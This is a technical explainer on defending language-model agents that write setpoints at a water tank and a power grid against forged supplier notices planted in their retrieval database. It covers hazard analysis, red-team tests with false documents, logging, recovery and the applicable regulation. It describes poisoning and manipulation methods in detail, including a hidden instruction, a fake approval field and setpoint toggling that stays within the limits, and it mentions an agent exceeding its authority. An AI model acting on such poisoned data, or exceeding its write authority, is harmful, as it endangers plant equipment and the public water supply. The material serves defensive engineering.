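False information can get past network isolation through a person who acts on it. Suppose a second forged notice says that the float switch should sit 12 percentage points higher. An engineer finds it through the advisory agent, drives to the tank and moves the float from 90% to 102%, where the water will never reach it. CISA's warning that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions therefore has to cover the facts they supply to the people who do. Staff can catch this mistake by filling the tank under supervision after any change to the switch and confirming that the pump stops at 90%.

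### Starting from the worst outcome

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, which assumes that a skilled and persistent attacker will get in. Engineers therefore start with the few outcomes the organisation could not tolerate and work backwards from them.

| Stage | What the team does | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence prioritisation | Chooses the worst credible events | The pump room floods and the town has no water for weeks |
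| System-of-systems analysis | Maps the equipment, software, people and suppliers involved | Pump, PLC, switch, agents, supplier notices, contractor logins |
| Consequence-based targeting | Works out how an attacker could cause the event and what they would need to know | A forged notice arrives while the switch is out of service; the attacker needs the safety study |
| Mitigations and protections | Changes the design to prevent the event or limit the damage | A larger overflow pipe, and pump motors mounted above flood level |

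Raising the motors means an overflow wets the floor instead of causing a disaster, though it doesn't make an overflow less likely. The protection works whether the cause is a forged notice, an agent that exceeds its authority or a burst pipe, so the team doesn't have to predict which one will happen. The targeting stage also identifies the documents an attacker would need most, which helps the plant decide what to leave out of its retrieval database.

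The method takes a lot of time from people who know the plant well, and moving motors in an existing building is expensive. The method also depends on which failures the team thinks of, so a team that considers only flooding might not protect the town against an empty tank.

### Harm within the limits

A false document can cause damage without pushing the process to the extremes that protective devices stop. If the tank is 77% full and its setpoint alternates between 70% and 85% every minute, the pump will start about 30 times an hour, even though both values are within the permitted range. A large motor may tolerate only a few starts an hour before it overheats. The limit of one point an hour or a minimum time between starts would prevent this. Protection can cause similar wear. Hobbs and colleagues note that switching rapidly between the main and backup controllers can wear out actuators,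 and they suggest waiting for a separate release condition before returning control to the main controller.

Other losses are slower. A forged tariff notice could make an agent pump water when electricity is most expensive. A tank kept nearly full while demand is low holds its water longer, which gives the chlorine more time to decay. In a factory, a recipe that is 2% wrong can spoil a week's production without overheating any vessel.

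A safety instrumented system isn't meant to catch any of this. Staff are more likely to notice it in figures such as motor starts per day, energy used per cubic metre pumped and laboratory results, as long as they don't leave the comparison to an agent that reads the same documents. Narrower limits would reduce the possible damage, but they would also remove some of the freedom that makes the agent useful.

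### Processes with no simple safe state

Stopping the pump is safe for the pump room, but the town still needs water. If the switch trips at 90% and the town draws 1 cubic metre a minute, the tank will be empty after 90 minutes. "Pump off" is a safe state only until then, so the plant also needs a low-level alarm and a way to run the pump by hand.

Aircraft designers face a harder version of the problem, because an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues describe backup plans that keep the vehicle moving safely, such as flying an aircraft in a circle or putting a spacecraft into a safe orbit. Their examples also show that the right response to a fault depends on the process. The F-16's system doesn't act if one of its supporting systems has failed, since a wrong manoeuvre could fly the aircraft into the ground. A broken wire at the tank should instead trigger the protection.

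A power grid has no safe state equivalent to "pump off". Generation has to match demand from second to second, and disconnecting a power station to protect it moves its load to the others. If they can't carry the extra load, their own protection may disconnect them too, and a blackout spreads. Grid operators can disconnect some customers to keep supplying the rest, but this also causes harm. Protective functions can also conflict. In one aircraft design described by Hobbs and colleagues, the system gives priority to avoiding the ground, even if that takes the aircraft into a no-fly zone.

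The Simplex idea still applies to a grid, but the safety controller has to keep the grid running. It could return to a generation schedule that operators have already checked and let conventional automatic controls correct the remaining differences between generation and demand. The schedule would fit less well as demand changed, so people would have to replace it within hours.

Operators can also limit how much of the grid the agents control. Suppose a grid keeps enough spare capacity to survive the sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts, and each agent controls 200 megawatts. The grid could then survive losing everything that one misled agent controls. But ten agents that search the same poisoned database could withdraw 2,000 megawatts at once, so the limit has to apply to all of them together.

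## Testing, monitoring, recovery and legal duties

After installing the protections described so far, from signature checks to the float switch, the tank's owner has to show that the plant is fit to run with its agents. This work begins with a hazard analysis, because tests cover only the failures that somebody has thought of.

### One unsafe command, analysed with STPA

When the forged notice raises the setpoint, no component at the tank has failed. The sensor is accurate, the control agent has permission to write, and the PLC carries out the request. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can happen without a component failure. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded, which was normal for these sensors. The software took the signals to mean that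 the craft had landed and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

Analysts list the hazards, draw a diagram of what controls what, and look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, causes harm, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, lasts too long, or stops too soon. For each unsafe action, analysts must state the real condition that makes it unsafe. For example, a setpoint of 100% is dangerous only if the tank's sensor is accurate. If the sensor really did read 20 points high, that setpoint would stop the pump when the tank was 80% full, which is the right level.

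The analysts then work backwards to the controller's process model, meaning the beliefs on which it bases its decisions. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) links misleading feedback to a false belief, an unsafe command and a loss.

| Step | At the tank |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The water rises above 90% |
| Unsafe control action | The control agent writes a setpoint of 100% while the level sensor is accurate |
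| False belief | The sensor reads 20 points high |
| How the belief arises | The advisory agent retrieves the forged notice but not Monday's log entry, and its recommendation doesn't name a source |
| Requirement | The PLC rejects any setpoint above 85%, and only an engineer who has measured the depth may change the sensor's calibration |

The supplier notice is external information, as distinct from feedback from the tank or an order from another controller. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes wrong or missing external information among the causes of unsafe commands. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas add the question of how an adversary could inject, fake, alter or intercept the information. An analyst who asks this about supplier notices can find the forgery without knowing anything about language models.

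Reversing the unsafe control action gives a first version of the requirement, that the control agent must not write 100% while the sensor is accurate. The agent cannot tell whether the sensor is accurate, so the table gives a version that the PLC and an engineer can enforce. The entry stays despite the float switch, because STPA assumes the worst case and existing safeguards may fail.

Looking for missing commands reveals the opposite danger, in which a sensor really does read high and nobody corrects it. The new requirement makes this more likely because a true correction has to wait until someone visits the tank, so the requirement needs a deadline for the visit, such as 24 hours.

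Leveson and Thomas report that STPA, a hazard analysis method, found everything older methods found, and more, at lower cost, but they are describing their own method. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls STPA labour-intensive and applies it to a tool that uses a language model to do some of the work. One hazard the paper identifies is that a tampered system description could steer the analysis. A plant that lets an agent draft its hazard analysis from a poisoned database would face the same hazard.

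### Planting false documents in a copy of the database

CISA advises owners to test first on equipment built for testing, where crude tests are quick to repeat, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the running plant.

For the tank, testers can copy the retrieval database and send false documents to the copy through the inbox and folders that real ones use. This tests the ingestion program, the signature checks and the human reviewers as well as the agents. The false documents could include notices of a 20-point and a 2-point error, a hidden instruction, a fake approval field, and a genuine supplier's table with two columns reversed. The tests should also include true corrections, because a system that ignored every notice would pass all the other tests.

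For each document, the testers record whether the search retrieved it, whether the recommendation changed, whether the control agent requested a write, and whether the PLC accepted the write. If the PLC rejects a write prompted by a forged document, the tank is safe, but every earlier defence has failed.

The copy contains the same network diagrams and safety studies as the original, and CISA warns against exposing production data in test systems. Using invented documents would protect the plant's confidential information, but it would also change which passages rank highest in a search.

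### A real controller and a simulated tank

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real PLC to a simulated process, as PLCBench did. In a test of the tank, the PLC runs the plant's own control program but the water is simulated, so testers can let the tank overflow. The test can catch a connector that writes 80 for 80% to a PLC that stores tenths of a percent, where 80 means 8%. It can't reveal a stuck float or a blocked pipe unless someone has built that fault into the simulation.

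Every test run has to start from the same state. The PLC keeps its last setpoint and the agents keep their notes, so testers must reset both and confirm that the reset worked. Zhou and colleagues did this with their controllers between PLCBench runs.

### Attackers who adapt, and repeated tests

A defence can pass a fixed set of forgeries because its designers have already seen them. Some testers, none of whom built the defence, should therefore act as attackers who know how it works, see why each attempt failed and try again. The owner sets a time limit in advance, such as ten working days, and records how many attempts they needed for the first success. Every successful attack is then added to the fixed set.

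The owner should repeat the whole programme whenever the model or a tool changes. A new model may respond differently to the same notice, and a new tool adds an edge to the attack graph. If an outside company hosts the model, the contract should require that company to warn the owner of any change.

The document set may change every day, which is too often to repeat the full test programme each time. The plant can run a fixed set of tests every night and save the full programme for large additions or for documents about hazardous equipment. Adding a hundred manuals, for example, could move the technician's log entry from third to thirtieth in the retrieval results, even if nobody changes the agents.

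### What 100 clean trials show

Suppose the testers send 100 forged notices and none leads to an unsafe write. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of 100 clean trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A system that fails 3% of the time could therefore still pass, but only about one time in 20. For larger numbers of trials, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean trials. The 240 PLCBench runs took 118 hours of controller time, about half an hour each. At that rate, 3,000 trials would occupy one PLC for two months.

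The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred rewordings of one notice may provide little more evidence than a single trial, because the agents are likely to treat them all alike.

The bound applies only to notices drawn at random from the same source as the test notices, and an adaptive attacker does not choose notices at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past every defence. A random test of 100 notices would miss it 99% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every notice, which makes the failure rate 100%.

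If the PLC stores the setpoint as a 16-bit number, the owner can test its limit on all 65,536 possible values instead of a sample. A test rig that sends five values a second would finish in under four hours. If the PLC rejects every value outside 70% to 85%, the limit holds for any setpoint an agent could send, whatever document prompted it. The result applies only to that version of the program, and it doesn't cover other commands or rules that depend on earlier writes, such as a limit of one point an hour. Still, it is much stronger evidence than any number of clean trials with the agents, so the owner's case for safety should rest mainly on the PLC and the float switch.

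### Tracing a command to its passages

An investigator who finds the setpoint at 100% has to trace the change from the PLC back to the notice. CISA recommends logging an AI system under its own identity, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. The tank's log needs several linked records for each setpoint change.

| Record | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| Time, old value, new value and the PLC's response | Match the log to the historian, since the PLC can't store a request number |
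| Agent, model version and settings | Repeat the request with the same model |
| A request number shared by every message and tool call | Connect the recommendation to the write |
| Text, hash, source and rank of each passage, including the next few that missed the cut | Find the forged notice and the log entry it displaced |
| Notes the agents read or saved, with their sources | Follow the false claim after someone deletes the notice |
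| Who approved the change, and what the screen showed | Learn what the operator knew |

A log can also be incomplete. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists an unlogged model call as a separate hazard. Software can compare every setpoint change in the historian with the agents' log and raise an alarm for any change that has no matching entry. The agents should be able to add log entries but not edit them.

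The log shows which passages the model received, but not which one changed its answer. To test whether the notice did, an investigator can repeat the request 20 times with it and 20 times without it. If the agent recommends 100% in 19 of the runs with the notice and in none of the others, the notice is almost certainly the cause. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence, because the model generates it the same way it generates any other text.

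Staff can also look for poisoned data before a setpoint changes. Every morning, a program could ask the advisory agent how accurate the tank's sensor is and compare the answer with an approved one. This check covers only the chosen questions, so it supplements the log rather than replacing it.

### Recovery from a poisoned database

Suppose an engineer discovers the forgery on 20 June, and the log shows that it arrived on 3 March. The plant should recover in this order:

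1. Remove the agents' write access. Staff revoke the control agent's credentials and block its account at the connector, then copy the logs, database and saved notes as evidence.
2. Run the plant by conventional means. An operator enters the normal setpoint of 80%, the PLC controls the pump, and someone measures the water. Staff check every setting the agents could have changed against a signed master copy.
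3. Find every decision that used the false passage.
4. Restore a clean database.
5. Purge the agents' saved notes.

Finding the decisions is likely to take longest, because the false claim may have spread. Let A₀ be the set of false passages. The search repeats

A_{n+1} = A_n ∪ {x : x used something in A_n}

until it adds nothing new. For example, the notice might have influenced 12 recommendations and one saved note, and the note might have influenced seven more recommendations. A search for the notice alone would miss those seven. The agents' log also won't show what people did with the answers. An engineer may have moved the float switch, so staff have to check work orders and ask colleagues about decisions since 3 March.

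A backup from 2 March doesn't contain the notice, but it also lacks more than 15 weeks of genuine documents. Staff can check those documents and add them back, or rebuild the whole index from verified originals. They must also delete the forged file from the folder that the ingestion program reads, or the program may restore it that night.

If the agents' notes record their sources, staff can delete only the affected ones. Otherwise, they should delete every note saved since 3 March. The agents must stay off until both the database and the notes are clean, because an agent could copy a false note back into the database. Staff then repeat the tests with this forgery added and restore, in stages, the agents' rights to read, advise and write.

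CISA asks owners to include attacks on AI systems and failures of those systems in their incident response plans. Staff should rehearse the plan, partly so they know who can revoke the control agent's account overnight.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Machinery now follows a separate route, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation by the same date.

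The amendment also redefined "safety component". The term excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as automation or performance optimisation, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A control agent that saves electricity at the tank may or may not qualify. Its failure could flood the pump room, though the float switch should prevent that, and the new definition doesn't specify whether to assume that other safeguards work. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

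If the agent is high-risk, its provider must build in automatic logs, human oversight and protection against manipulation. The plant must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, but six months of logs would be too few to trace a notice that had been in the database for a year. The Act's data-quality rules cover training, validation and testing data, so they don't normally apply to a retrieval database. A separate rule requires input data under the plant's control to be "relevant and sufficiently representative", but it offers little protection against the forged notice, which is highly relevant.

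Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Any plant that uses AI must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of it. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but the code creates no duty for plants.

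### NIS2 and the North American grid standards

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, applies through national laws that were due by October 2024, a deadline many countries missed. It generally covers medium-sized and larger organisations in sectors including energy, drinking water and waste water. They must control access, plan for backups and recovery, and manage risks to their systems, including those from suppliers. After learning of a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

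NIS2 defines security to include the authenticity and integrity of stored data, so a plant would have good reason to treat the forged notice as a security problem, even though the directive has no specific rules for language-model agents or retrieval databases. Its reporting deadlines help only if somebody recognises the forgery.

The NERC CIP standards are mandatory for owners and operators of the bulk power grid in the United States and much of Canada. They don't cover waterworks. Their strictest rules apply to computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A computer running an agent that writes setpoints to a large power station would probably qualify. The retrieval database is less likely to qualify if a person has to act on its contents, and its status is debatable if agents act on them automatically.

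The standards require owners to protect sensitive information about these systems, so a database of network diagrams needs access controls. For the more important systems, owners must also record changes to software and verify the source of new software where the supplier provides a way. Neither rule would require anyone to check a supplier's notice, because a notice isn't software. CIP-015-1, approved by the US energy regulator in 2025, adds monitoring inside protected networks, with compliance phased in from 2028. That monitoring could catch an intruder's connection, but the control agent's false setpoint would look like normal traffic.

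| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Retrieval data | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, staff knowledge | In force | No specific rule | Covered like any other AI |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Covered as input data, which must be relevant and representative | Covered if they are safety components |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws | Covered by general duties to protect data | No specific rule |
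| NERC CIP | In force for the bulk power grid | Confidentiality of sensitive grid information | No specific rule, but the computers they run on may qualify |

A small European water company that installs the three agents before December 2027 could fall outside nearly all of these rules. It may be below NIS2's size threshold, and the AI Act's high-risk duties might not apply unless the company later significantly changed the agents' design.
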